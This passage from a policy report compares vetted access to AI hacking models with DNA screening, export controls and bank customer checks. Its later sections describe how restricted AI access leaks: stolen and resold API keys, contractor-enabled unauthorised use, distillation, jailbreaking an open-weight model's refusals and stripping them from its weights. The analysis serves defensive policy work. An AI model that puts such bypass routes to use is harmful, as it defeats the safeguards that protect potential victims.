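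Legal duties appear to work better than appeals to conscience. After France publicised its rules on certain pieces of dangerous DNA in 2024, suppliers serving French researchers began adopting screening tools, including companies that had earlier turned down free ones. Edison and colleagues give no figures, but the timing fits their argument that companies will screen if their competitors have to. Major American suppliers have endorsed a law covering the whole US market. Mehta and Hopkins note that such rules can also favour large companies, which can more easily afford to comply.

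A US screening law could affect suppliers abroad, because American buyers account for 30% to 40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA. Mehta and Hopkins argue that foreign suppliers would have to screen in order to sell to Americans, so the law could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders, but not the rest. Chinese suppliers, which the MIT team didn't test, have an estimated 40% of the world market, although the largest, such as BGI, belong to the consortium and say that they screen.

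### Vetted access to data and design tools

A complete list of the dangerous sequences that screening looks for would help an attacker, and some commenters on the US guidance warned against publishing one. SecureDNA compares orders with its database in encrypted form, so the customer's design stays confidential and nobody can mine the database for hazards.

Researchers who discover a weakness in screening software have a harder choice about what to publish. Suppliers need the details to fix it and other scientists need them to check the finding, but an attacker could use them too. In 2025, Wittmann and colleagues published a study in *Science* on whether screening software recognises proteins that AI has redesigned, but released the sensitive data in tiers through IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation. The researchers therefore don't have to judge strangers' requests themselves,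 and the few specialists who need the data can apply to IBBIS. But once a recipient has a copy of the files, IBBIS can't withdraw it the way a developer can close an account.

NTI and others have proposed similar controls, called managed access, for biological design tools. These are AI models that suggest new proteins or other biological sequences, or predict the effects of changing existing ones. Low-risk tools would stay open, and the riskiest would be restricted to users with a verified need. This is much the same as differential access in cybersecurity, but many biological design tools come from academic laboratories that are used to publishing everything. A laboratory that wanted to control access would have to host its model, check its users and pay for both.

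Edison and colleagues note that developers of these tools explicitly assume better protections will exist elsewhere. If they mean DNA screening, they shouldn't rely on it yet, judging by the 36 parcels. Redesigned proteins also make sequence screening harder, because the software looks for resemblance to known hazards. That strengthens the case for checking people at the design stage as well as at the point of sale.

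### How far the comparison with AI holds

A DNA supplier can inspect each order before shipping it. If a specialist needs a day to reach a biosafety officer, the researcher waits. AI models answer in seconds, and a security team may send thousands of requests during one job. A developer can use software to hold back suspicious answers, but it can't make a phone call about each one. AI programmes therefore do most of their checking in advance, on the people who want access.

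AI developers have more control after granting access than DNA suppliers have after delivery. A DNA supplier can't see what happens in the customer's laboratory or get the molecule back. OpenAI or Anthropic can watch how a customer uses the model, notice a change and cut off access. Evidence from DNA screening is therefore most useful for judging the initial check, and much less useful for judging how well monitoring can make up for admitting the wrong customer.

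DNA suppliers also have clearer facts to work with. They can determine whether a sequence comes from the 1918 virus, and governments publish lists of regulated organisms. No such list exists for requests to find flaws in code. This difference is shrinking because regulators now want suppliers to catch sequences based on what they do as well as the organism they come from, and several commenters on the US guidance found the definition based on function ambiguous. Suppliers can also ask a biosafety officer about a customer's project. The nearest equivalent in cybersecurity is the owner of the system being tested, but Anthropic takes the applicant's word that the owner has agreed to the test.

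AI developers and DNA suppliers can both miss a plan that somebody has divided into innocent-looking parts. The Chinese spies who used Claude in 2025 broke their attacks into small tasks, and a DNA supplier sees only the orders it receives. Edison and colleagues want an international system that would track orders for regulated pieces of DNA across companies without exposing customers' designs. AI developers would need something similar to spot a user who spreads an operation over several companies' models, but prompts are much harder to compare than DNA sequences.

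In DNA synthesis, one careless company can undo the screening done by all the others, because a gene is the same whoever makes it. AI models differ in strength, so vetting by a leading developer can hold attackers back even if its competitors do nothing, but only while its model stays ahead. Once competitors catch up, the most serious case is an open-weight model, because its users no longer need a supplier. The closest equivalent in biology is the benchtop synthesizer. The new US policy requires these machines to refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Open-weight models would be hard to lock in this way because their users can retrain them.

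## What export controls and bank customer checks show

For most of the past twenty years, DNA suppliers could choose whether to screen their customers. American exporters and banks must screen theirs by law, and the government can fine or prosecute them if they don't. Their record shows what legal force adds to customer checks and which problems remain.

### How an export is approved and checked

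Export controls cover goods, software and technology that have military as well as civilian uses. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers most of these rules, including the ones it used against Anthropic in June. A sale that needs a licence can go through six steps:

1. **Licence application.** The seller tells BIS what it wants to export, who will receive it and why.
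2. **End-user statement.** The buyer declares in writing how it will use the item and, typically, promises not to pass it on without permission.
3. **Restricted-party lists.** The seller compares everyone involved with government lists. The best known is the Entity List. Sellers typically need a licence to supply anyone on it, and BIS usually starts from the presumption that it will refuse.
4. **Pre-licence check.** An official may visit the buyer before BIS decides.
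5. **Post-shipment verification.** An official may visit after delivery to see whether the item is there and whether the buyer uses it as declared.
6. **Penalties.** BIS can fine violators or bar them from exporting, and prosecutors can seek prison sentences.

Both kinds of visit are called end-use checks. The official rates each check favourable, unfavourable or unverified. A check is unverified if the official could not complete it, for instance because the company was not at its address.

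BIS also has something close to an access tier, the validated end-user programme, which lets approved foreign buyers receive certain items without a licence for each order. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS export controls 2025 year review and 2026 mid year update* (2026) notes that BIS removed three facilities in China from the programme at the end of 2025. BIS had decided that this standing permission was a loophole. A buyer can therefore lose trusted status because policy changes, even if it has done nothing wrong.

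### Few inspectors, and little follow-up

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. The findings of a House bill, copied on congress.wiki, list over 1,400 checks in 60 countries for the previous year. Only 54 of the 1,840 were pre-licence checks. BIS handles about 30,500 licence applications a year, roughly 560 for each pre-licence check, so it decides nearly all of them from documents and intelligence, without a visit.

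Officers at American embassies and consulates carried out about 88% of the checks. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reported 12 such officers in June 2025, or about 135 checks each. In July 2026, Kessler told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026) that the enforcement unit had 299 positions, with 25 officials overseas, and asked for 669, with 65 overseas. Commerce's trade-promotion staff also do some of the checks, although their main job is to help American companies sell abroad. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found no guidance on how to separate these duties. An AI developer that vets its own paying customers has a similar conflict of interest.

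The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 642 post-shipment verifications of exports to China and Hong Kong in five years, or about one for every 14,600 exports. This ratio makes the system look worse than it is because, as BIS pointed out in reply to a similar audit on Russia, most American exports don't fall under its rules, and many, such as farm products, pose little risk.

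BIS's handling of the shipments it had itself identified as risky is harder to excuse. BIS management learned from the auditors that 99 of the 642 verifications were still open months or years later, and that nobody had carried out 23 of them.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) covered fiscal years 2022 and 2023. Officials carried out 676 checks in that period, relating mainly to Russia or Belarus. The auditors reviewed 157 of them, including all 38 that officials had rated unfavourable and all 94 rated unverified. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued that a failure rate of almost 20% shows that the checks work. The checks did find problems, but BIS had aimed them at suspicious shipments, so the rate is weak evidence of how many violations it missed.

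When a check cannot verify a buyer, staff are supposed to put the buyer on an internal watch list within days. They did so on time in 26 of the 94 cases, and they never added 15 of the buyers. In one case, an officer found that a company had no premises in Hong Kong, where it was supposed to receive the goods, and recommended adding it to the public Unverified List. Nobody nominated the company for the list, which supervisors blamed on staff turnover.

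AI developers can avoid part of this problem because their software can suspend an account as soon as a check fails, but someone would still have to warn other developers.

### Who pays the penalties

BIS says that civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. The 2025 total includes $95 million from Cadence Design Systems for exporting chip-design products to parties in China on the Entity List. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million over chip-making equipment.

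Fines like these give large companies a strong reason to check their customers, but they have much less effect on a front company abroad, which can close and reopen under another name. BIS also reports 65 convictions in fiscal year 2025, but this is a poor measure of how well it protects advanced technology. Those convicted include people who sent guns to Mexico and one who filed false export papers for stolen vehicles.

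### Smuggled AI chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, thought at first that little was getting through. CNAS (2023) guessed that smugglers would bring in hundreds of chips that year, or perhaps a few thousand. Later estimates are far higher:

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
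|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2025 | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | All years to the end of 2025 | Equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) modelled two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy fairly small batches from resellers in third countries and send them on to China. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies abroad, which buy large numbers of chips directly and pass on a portion. The model draws a plausible value for each unknown, such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders, and repeats this many times to get a range of totals. Where possible, the values come from known cases, mainly ones described in news reports.

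*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, combines two estimates of chip smuggling, one based on chips that reportedly left legitimate supply chains and the other on the black market in China. For the first estimate, public allegations added up to nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents. To allow for undetected smuggling, Epoch assumed that investigators and journalists had found between 10% and 80% of the diverted chips, most likely about a quarter. It based that guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and names it as the biggest source of uncertainty in the supply-chain estimate.

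The two studies broadly agree, but this is weak confirmation because Epoch took some of its assumptions about Chinese sellers from CNAS. Epoch's total also depends heavily on two unproven cases, which make up nearly 90% of the alleged computing power.

The larger case concerns Super Micro, an American server maker. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder who sat on its board, with conspiring to send servers worth $2.5 billion to China through companies in Southeast Asia. If the charges are true, better checks on buyers would not have been enough, because someone senior at the seller was helping the buyers. Prosecutors also allege that the company buying the servers could not have stored or used so many. An AI developer could look for similar mismatches between a customer's size and its use, such as a three-person firm that uses a hacking model as much as a large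 bank does.

The 2025 cases were smaller. Hao Global, a Texas company, pleaded guilty in a case in which, according to Epoch, about 1,800 H100 chips are thought to have reached China. Prosecutors also charged people behind Janford Realtor, a Florida company that prosecutors say never took part in a property deal. Epoch counts 400 older Nvidia chips in that case. A seller that compared the order with the company's supposed real estate business should have had questions.

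Site inspections don't always prevent smuggling. One $120 million order was so big that Nvidia's staff had to inspect the installation, yet Epoch still counts the order's 2,400 chips among those smuggled. A buyer can show an inspector a working data centre and move the servers afterwards.

CNAS estimated that three reported smuggling deals probably earned more than twice what BIS then spent on enforcement in a year. Even so, Chinese companies might have bought many more chips without the controls. On Epoch's central estimate, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power, and black-market buyers could pay up to twice the manufacturer's price.

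### Megaspeed and the time it takes to update a list

The second large case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Epoch cites Bloomberg reporting that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia's inspections of its sites accounted for about 86,000. Nobody has proved that the rest went to China.

Commerce opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and visited Megaspeed with the Singaporean authorities in June. Nvidia stopped selling to the company that month. The government did not move to put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List until November 2026, as Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reported. For about 17 months after Nvidia stopped its sales, a seller who checked only that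 list would not have known about Nvidia's decision or the government's investigation.

Officials may have had reasons to wait, since a listing can warn a suspect or harm an innocent company. But a shared list starts protecting other sellers only when a name appears on it. The effect of this listing is also disputed. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* quotes a former official who says the listing barely affects Megaspeed's access to Nvidia chips made in Taiwan. The article disputes this because another rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made.

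### The rule on subsidiaries

A company on the Entity List can often keep buying through a subsidiary that isn't on it. In September 2025 BIS tried to stop this with its Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions to any foreign company that listed parties own by 50% or more. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains that stakes add up, so two listed companies that own 30% and 20% of a foreign company would bring it under the rule. Control doesn't count, so a company would stay outside the rule even if a listed company held 49% of its shares and most of its board seats.

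The rule would make screening much harder because no government list names all the companies it covers, so sellers would have to find out who owns each customer. If they have reason to suspect that a customer has a listed owner but cannot establish the size of the stake, they may need to apply for a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026). Some honest companies with complicated ownership would probably lose suppliers that don't want to do the extra work.

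The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended its Affiliates Rule in November 2025. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension until 10 January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) connects the suspension to the trade truce with China, in which Washington agreed to suspend the rule and Beijing suspended limits on rare earth exports. A government that controls vetting can relax it in exchange for something else, and the loophole the rule was meant to close stays open during the suspension.

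### How banks check their customers

An American bank starts by collecting a new customer's name, address and identification number and verifying who they are. If the customer is a company, the bank usually also has to identify its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it, even through other companies. This generally means anyone with at least 25% of the shares and one person who runs the business. Anthropic asks organisations for a registration number, which can prove that a company exists without showing who controls it.

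The bank then watches the account. If a bakery starts receiving large transfers from abroad, software raises an alert and an employee looks for an explanation. If the employee doesn't find a good one, the bank sends a suspicious-activity report to the Treasury Department and is not allowed to tell the customer. This lets investigators trace the money without warning the suspect. An AI developer that immediately closes every suspicious account protects possible victims sooner but may learn less about who is using the account.

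### Thousands of requests for anonymous companies

Much of this depends on knowing who is behind a company. In *Global Shell Games* (2014), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and J. C. Sharman tested how easily somebody could hide that. Posing as consultants who wanted a company but preferred to stay anonymous, they sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 firms that set up companies, in over 180 countries. Under international standards, such firms should ask for proof of identity.

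In 48% of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it did not ask for any identity documents. Firms in well-known tax havens followed the standard more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. One likely reason is that many havens had come under pressure to license and inspect these firms, while American states mostly did not require them to identify owners.

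The researchers varied the emails at random to see what affected the firms' responses. Mentioning the international rules did not make firms more likely to follow them. Offering extra money made firms less likely to ask for certified documents. Signs that a customer might be a criminal had surprisingly little effect.

Many firms never replied, some perhaps because they found the customer suspicious, so the percentages don't show how all firms would behave. The researchers also didn't complete the purchases, and a firm might have asked for documents later. Even so, this is better evidence than any AI access programme has published, because the researchers knew which customers were false and could compare different approaches. Vetted access programmes could use the same method to test whether a paid intermediary or a more profitable contract makes their staff less careful.

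### How much criminal money the checks stop

The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1% of criminal money worldwide, probably about 0.2%. Europol estimated in 2016 that authorities in the European Union provisionally seized or froze about 2.2% of criminal proceeds and finally confiscated 1.1%.

These figures are rough, because nobody knows how much money criminals make. They also leave out crimes that people abandoned because they couldn't move the money, and the extra fees that launderers charge because banks are watching. But police find some of the seized money without a bank's help, so banks contribute less to seizures than the figures suggest. The figures are strong evidence that most criminal money gets through, but they don't show how much more crime there would be without the checks.

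TD Bank shows how a large institution can have the required system and hardly use it. In October 2024 the bank pleaded guilty and agreed to pay about $3.1 billion to American authorities. According to the Justice Department, the bank's automated monitoring left out 92% of transactions by volume from 2018 to April 2024, worth about $18.3 trillion. Executives had kept the budget for these controls flat while the bank grew. Three networks moved more than $670 million in criminal money through the bank's accounts, and one of the networks gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000.

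That penalty was more than nine times the total BIS says it imposed in 2025. It came years after the failures began, so the threat of it had not been enough to stop them. Regulators also capped the assets of TD's American retail business and required independent monitoring. These measures probably matter more from now on, because a bank can't treat a limit on its growth as just another cost.

### Customer checks for cloud computing

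In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed applying the banks' approach to companies that rent out computing power. Training the most advanced AI models takes huge numbers of chips, which many developers rent. Egan and Heim suggested that cloud companies identify customers whose use exceeds a threshold, keep records and report high-risk cases to the government. The government could then notice dangerous projects and stop Chinese companies from renting chips they are not allowed to buy. Most customers would stay well below the threshold and would not have to prove anything.

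In January 2024 Commerce proposed a broader rule. It would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of all their foreign customers, make foreign resellers do the same, and report foreigners who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting duty was based on President Biden's AI order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, before Commerce had issued a final rule. The identity checks were based on an older order from Trump's first term, so the revocation did not remove their legal basis.

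A BIS rule revived part of the idea in a different form on 16 November 2026. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that sellers now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will give companies based in China, or in certain other countries, more computing power than about 750 H100 chips provide. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those countries. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate who owns or controls their customers.

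Commerce's power over remote use of software is doubtful, as the dispute over Anthropic's models showed. The November rule partly avoids this problem because it controls shipment of the chips, which is plainly an export. It would do little to stop someone from using a hacking model through an ordinary account, since an attack needs far less computing power than training. Customers can also split their use among unconnected providers, as they can with DNA orders.

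### What AI programmes could borrow, and what it would cost

Several DNA suppliers excused their weak vetting by saying that careful companies lose customers to careless ones. A legal duty to vet customers would remove that excuse. The shell-company experiment suggests that inspections would be needed to enforce the duty, because reminding firms of the rules had no effect.

Shared lists would make it harder for somebody expelled by OpenAI to start again at Anthropic. They would need to cover owners as well as names, or an expelled customer could apply through a new company. Shared lists could also shut a wrongly banned researcher out everywhere, whereas today that researcher can try another developer. Anyone listed should therefore be able to see the reason, where that is safe, and appeal to somebody who didn't make the original decision.

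Continuing monitoring should work better in AI than in export control. Chip sellers, like DNA suppliers, cannot track their product after delivery, so CNAS wants chips that can verify their location. TD Bank's failure suggests that auditors should ask what share of the activity the monitoring covers.

Penalties would have to fall on the developer as well as the customer, because the customer may be a front company with no assets. The developer's penalty should depend on whether it ran reasonable checks. If every missed impostor led to a large fine, developers would protect themselves by refusing anyone unusual. Banks already do this, a practice known as "de-risking". The US Treasury reported in 2023 that it particularly affects small money-transfer firms, charities that work in dangerous countries and small foreign banks. In AI, independent researchers and defenders in poorer countries would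 probably be the first to lose access.

Fear of penalties also produces paperwork, because a bank can get into trouble for failing to file a report but rarely for filing a useless one. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, a median of about 4% of suspicious-activity reports led to any follow-up from law enforcement. The true share of useful reports is probably higher, since the institute wants lighter rules and investigators may search old reports without contacting the bank. But counting reports or end-use checks only measures how much work people do. A regulator could test whether they catch anyone by sending false customers, as Findley and his colleagues did, and make the penalty depend partly on the result.

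## How restricted access spreads

Even a developer that judged every applicant correctly would not fully control who ends up with the capability. Outsiders can gain access through a supplier, steal or buy a login, or wait until somebody else builds an equally good model. These routes differ in what an outsider gets and in whether the developer can take it back.

| Route | What the outsider gets | Can the developer end it? |
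|---|---|---|
| Contractor or vendor | Use of the hosted model | Yes, once it notices |
| Stolen login or key | Use of the hosted model with the victim's permissions | Yes, once somebody notices |
| Resale | The same, often shared among many buyers | One key at a time, while the seller looks for new ones |
| Product built on the model | Whatever the product lets its users do | Yes, by cutting off the product |
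| Copying through outputs | A new model that imitates part of the original | Only while the copying is going on |
| Theft of the weights | The whole model, without outside filters or monitoring | No |
| Rival or open-weight model | A similar capability from somebody else | No |

### The outsiders who used Mythos Preview

On 21 April 2026 Bloomberg News reported that a small unauthorised group had been using Claude Mythos Preview since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. They belonged to a private Discord chat channel whose members collect information about unreleased AI models. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's report, adds that an employee of one of Anthropic's contractors seems to have helped them.

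The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which is good evidence that it could use the model in April. Its other claims are harder to check. The claim that it gained access on launch day comes from the group itself, according to Tech Brew's *Random Discord group got Anthropic Mythos before CISA* (2026). (CISA is the US civilian cyber defence agency.) The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the members tried harmless tasks such as building simple websites, and that Bloomberg's source claimed access to several other unreleased Anthropic models. The group reportedly still had access when the story appeared.

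Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", meaning systems that an outside supplier runs. It said it had no evidence that the access went beyond that supplier or affected its own systems. Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome, so outsiders cannot be certain when the access began, how many people had it or what they did with it.

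If the group's account is accurate, the leak did little damage to the defenders' head start, because a few curious people were using a model on servers that Anthropic could close to them, and they had no copy to pass on. The leak is more worrying as a failure of control. Access programmes set rules for customers, but a supplier's staff are not customers and never go through the application process. The earlier estimates of hijacked accounts counted only admitted users, so they leave out this route.

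David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people probably had access at the partner companies and that a leak "was bound to happen" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). He also assumed that China had already got in, but that is a guess, since the group's success shows only that outsiders could reach the model.

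The case also shows a gap in monitoring, because software that looks for hacking will not flag somebody building a simple website. To catch this group, Anthropic or its supplier would have had to notice that the wrong people were logged in. Two weeks passed between the launch and Bloomberg's report, and Anthropic did not say in its statement whether it had noticed anything in that time.

### Stolen accounts and the people who resell them

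Most people who want somebody else's AI access can buy it, so they don't need a contact at a supplier. Criminals break into a company's cloud account and run AI models at the company's expense, a crime known as LLMjacking. Google's threat researchers and Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, found victims in finance, retail, technology and transport. According to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*, some lost more than $100,000 in a day, and in some attacks the bill reached $1 million before the attackers lost access.

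Some criminals break in, and others collect the stolen access and sell it to subscribers. One resale service charged about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it claimed were the most advanced models, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs between $100 and $250. Google thinks the service could make a profit only with stolen keys. Someone who supplied it with keys made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million. The service also announced several outages, probably because victims had found the intrusions and cancelled their keys.

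Demand for AI accounts is growing. Google's report on stolen credentials, which SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) dates to 8 September 2026, described one server that held more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for AI services. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that the average advertised price of an AI account more than doubled during the year. Better security could also raise prices by making accounts harder to steal, but Google saw more sellers as well as more buyers, so rising demand is the likelier explanation.

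Neither Help Net Security nor Biometric Update mentions vetted tiers in its account of Google's findings. Their reports are evidence of a large trade in ordinary access, but not that anyone has sold a Daybreak Red or Red Team account. An ordinary account gives a buyer Astra with filters that block nearly all exploit writing, while a stolen Daybreak Blue login could loosen those filters. But a reseller who collects thousands of keys needs only one from a company in an access programme to sell vetted access, and might not know they had it until a customer used the key.

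Some of the access programmes' safeguards would help against this trade. An attacker used a key stolen from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, for about three weeks and consumed credits worth an estimated $600,000. Anthropic requires members to replace their keys at least every seven days. Under that rule, the stolen key would have stopped working within a week, though an attacker who still had access to the place it was stolen from might have taken the next one.

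Google's cases show the limits of other safeguards. By default, OpenAI accepts software requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved networks. In one of the intrusions, however, the attacker worked from inside the victim's own cloud systems, so the traffic came from legitimate addresses. Another group got around passwords and multi-factor authentication by tricking people into handing over proof that they had already logged in. The security of a member's AI account therefore depends on the security of its other computer systems.

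Victims usually discover a theft from a high bill. A thief who resells access to hundreds of subscribers uses so much that the victim notices within hours or days. A spy who wanted a hacking model for one operation would use far less, and nothing in the bill would stand out. Google's figures on losses probably reflect thefts involving heavy use more than the ones a developer of a restricted model should fear most.

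### Access through somebody else's product

People can also gain access through products that run on AI models. SecurityBrief reports that criminals want accounts for coding tools such as Cursor Pro and Devin, and that some now search victims' computers for coding assistants' settings files, which may contain keys in plain text.

The limits that OpenAI and Anthropic put on customer products mostly prevent people from reaching their restricted models this way. Someone with a stolen login for a security product that Anthropic allows can't ask the model to attack a bank, because the product returns only a result. They may still learn something useful, because a suggested patch for an unfixed flaw shows where the flaw is.

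### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, or training a new model on another model's answers, can be hard to spot because each request may look like ordinary use. Google counted more than 100,000 prompts in one campaign that tried to make its Gemini model reveal its reasoning, according to TechInformed's *Google disrupts Gemini model extraction attempts*. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that the attempts Google blocked in 2025 came from private companies and researchers around the world, not from state hacking groups. Anthropic also warned in February 2026 of large numbers of fraudulent accounts set up to copy its models.

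Vetting and filters make it harder to copy a model's restricted capabilities. Someone copying a model can learn only from the answers they receive, and the public versions refuse most requests for exploits. To collect enough exploits, they would need a vetted account and a very large number of requests, which should look unusual in a workspace reserved for one company's security team. The general programming and reasoning skills that a model also needs for hacking are easier to copy because nothing blocks them.

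Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fits this pattern. In July it did better at hacking overall than any earlier open-weight model, but it couldn't complete any full exploits in a test on 41 flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible explanation. A model that learned mainly from the answers of filtered models would probably have this weakness, but so would one whose developer trained it on few exploits, so the test results don't establish which explanation is correct.

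### Theft of the weights

Stealing the weights would be worse than any of these, because the thief could run the whole model where the developer can't see it or switch it off.

In October 2026 researchers at the firm Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) reports that they reached some sales, personnel and IT data, including internal messages. Anthropic says that they did not reach model weights, source code or customers' conversations, that its monitoring had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the access the same day. If that is right, either the controls around the weights held or the researchers never tested them. The incident shows that the company's outer defences were weaker than one would want around a model that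 it considers too dangerous for the public.

### How far open-weight models are behind

People can get a restricted capability without stealing it if an equally capable model becomes available for download. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how long this tends to take for hacking skills. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, it tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Zhipu AI (known abroad as Z.ai) and DeepSeek V4-Pro. For each, it looked for a closed model with a similar score and counted the months between the two release dates.

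The institute used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill such as finding a flaw or breaking a code. The other was a group of simulated networks in which a model must carry out a long attack from start to finish. The main simulation, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

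GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. On the long attack, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI concluded that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The open models were also cheaper to run. A full attempt at the long attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either of the Claude models that performed similarly.

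That range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was about five months behind on the short tasks, but on the long attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not among the best models even when it came out. V4-Pro's lag on that test must therefore have been more than seven months. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also did little to get the best out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

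### When the head start ended

If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, Glasswing's head start, counted from 7 April, would end between 7 August and 7 November 2026. This forecast is rough because AISI measured the lag using closed models released before April. It warned that its result did not predict when open models would match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made that month. If that jump is hard to repeat, the head start should last longer.

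The first was Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July with plans to publish the weights by 27 July. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British institute and its American counterpart found that the model completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. Mythos Preview did better in April, completing the attack in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop any of its attempts.

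The larger gap was in writing exploits. The institutes used ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 real flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Kimi K3 never got as far as running its own code on the target, while the best closed models did so for about 20 of the 41.

Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). When Anthropic tested it against Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built full exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. On a harder internal test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4% and Mythos Preview at 6%, while Kimi K3 scored zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*.

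Anthropic said on 29 September that models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived" (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*).

| Date in 2026 | Time since 7 April | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | None | Glasswing partners get Mythos Preview |
| 27 July | Over three and a half months | Planned date for Kimi K3's weights; the model falls short of Mythos Preview |
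| 7 August | Four months | Earliest end of the head start on AISI's range |
| August | About four to five months | Zhipu releases GLM-5.3 |
| 29 September | Under six months | Anthropic says models like Mythos Preview have arrived |
| 7 November | Seven months | Latest end of the head start on AISI's range |

So at least one open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits before the range ended, and probably near its start. The two tests measure only that skill, so they don't show whether GLM-5.3 can carry a long attack through a company's network as well as Mythos Preview did. Anthropic had estimated in June that many other AI companies would need 6 to 12 months to build models this strong. One company needed less than three. The estimate could still be right about many companies, but it was a poor guide to how soon the fastest one would get there.

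Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in warning about open ones. But CAISI, the American government's testing centre, published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, and Tom's Hardware reports that CAISI also found the model comparable to Mythos at automating exploits.

How much the release helps attackers depends partly on safeguards and cost. Fasano and colleagues got around GLM-5.3's refusals between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anyone who downloads the weights can also permanently remove most of the refusals. Running the full model takes far more computing power than a laptop has, but a criminal could run it on a company's cloud account after breaking in. A smaller version, given public information about two known flaws, built a working chain of exploits in eight hours for $20.40,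 with 20 minutes of human attention.

Rival closed models had caught up even earlier. GPT-5.5 made its jump in the same month as Mythos Preview, and by July four publicly released closed models had completed the 32-step attack in government tests. But the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, so an attacker with an ordinary account would have got much less help from them. Glasswing's head start therefore depended as much on other companies' safeguards as on Anthropic's list of partners.

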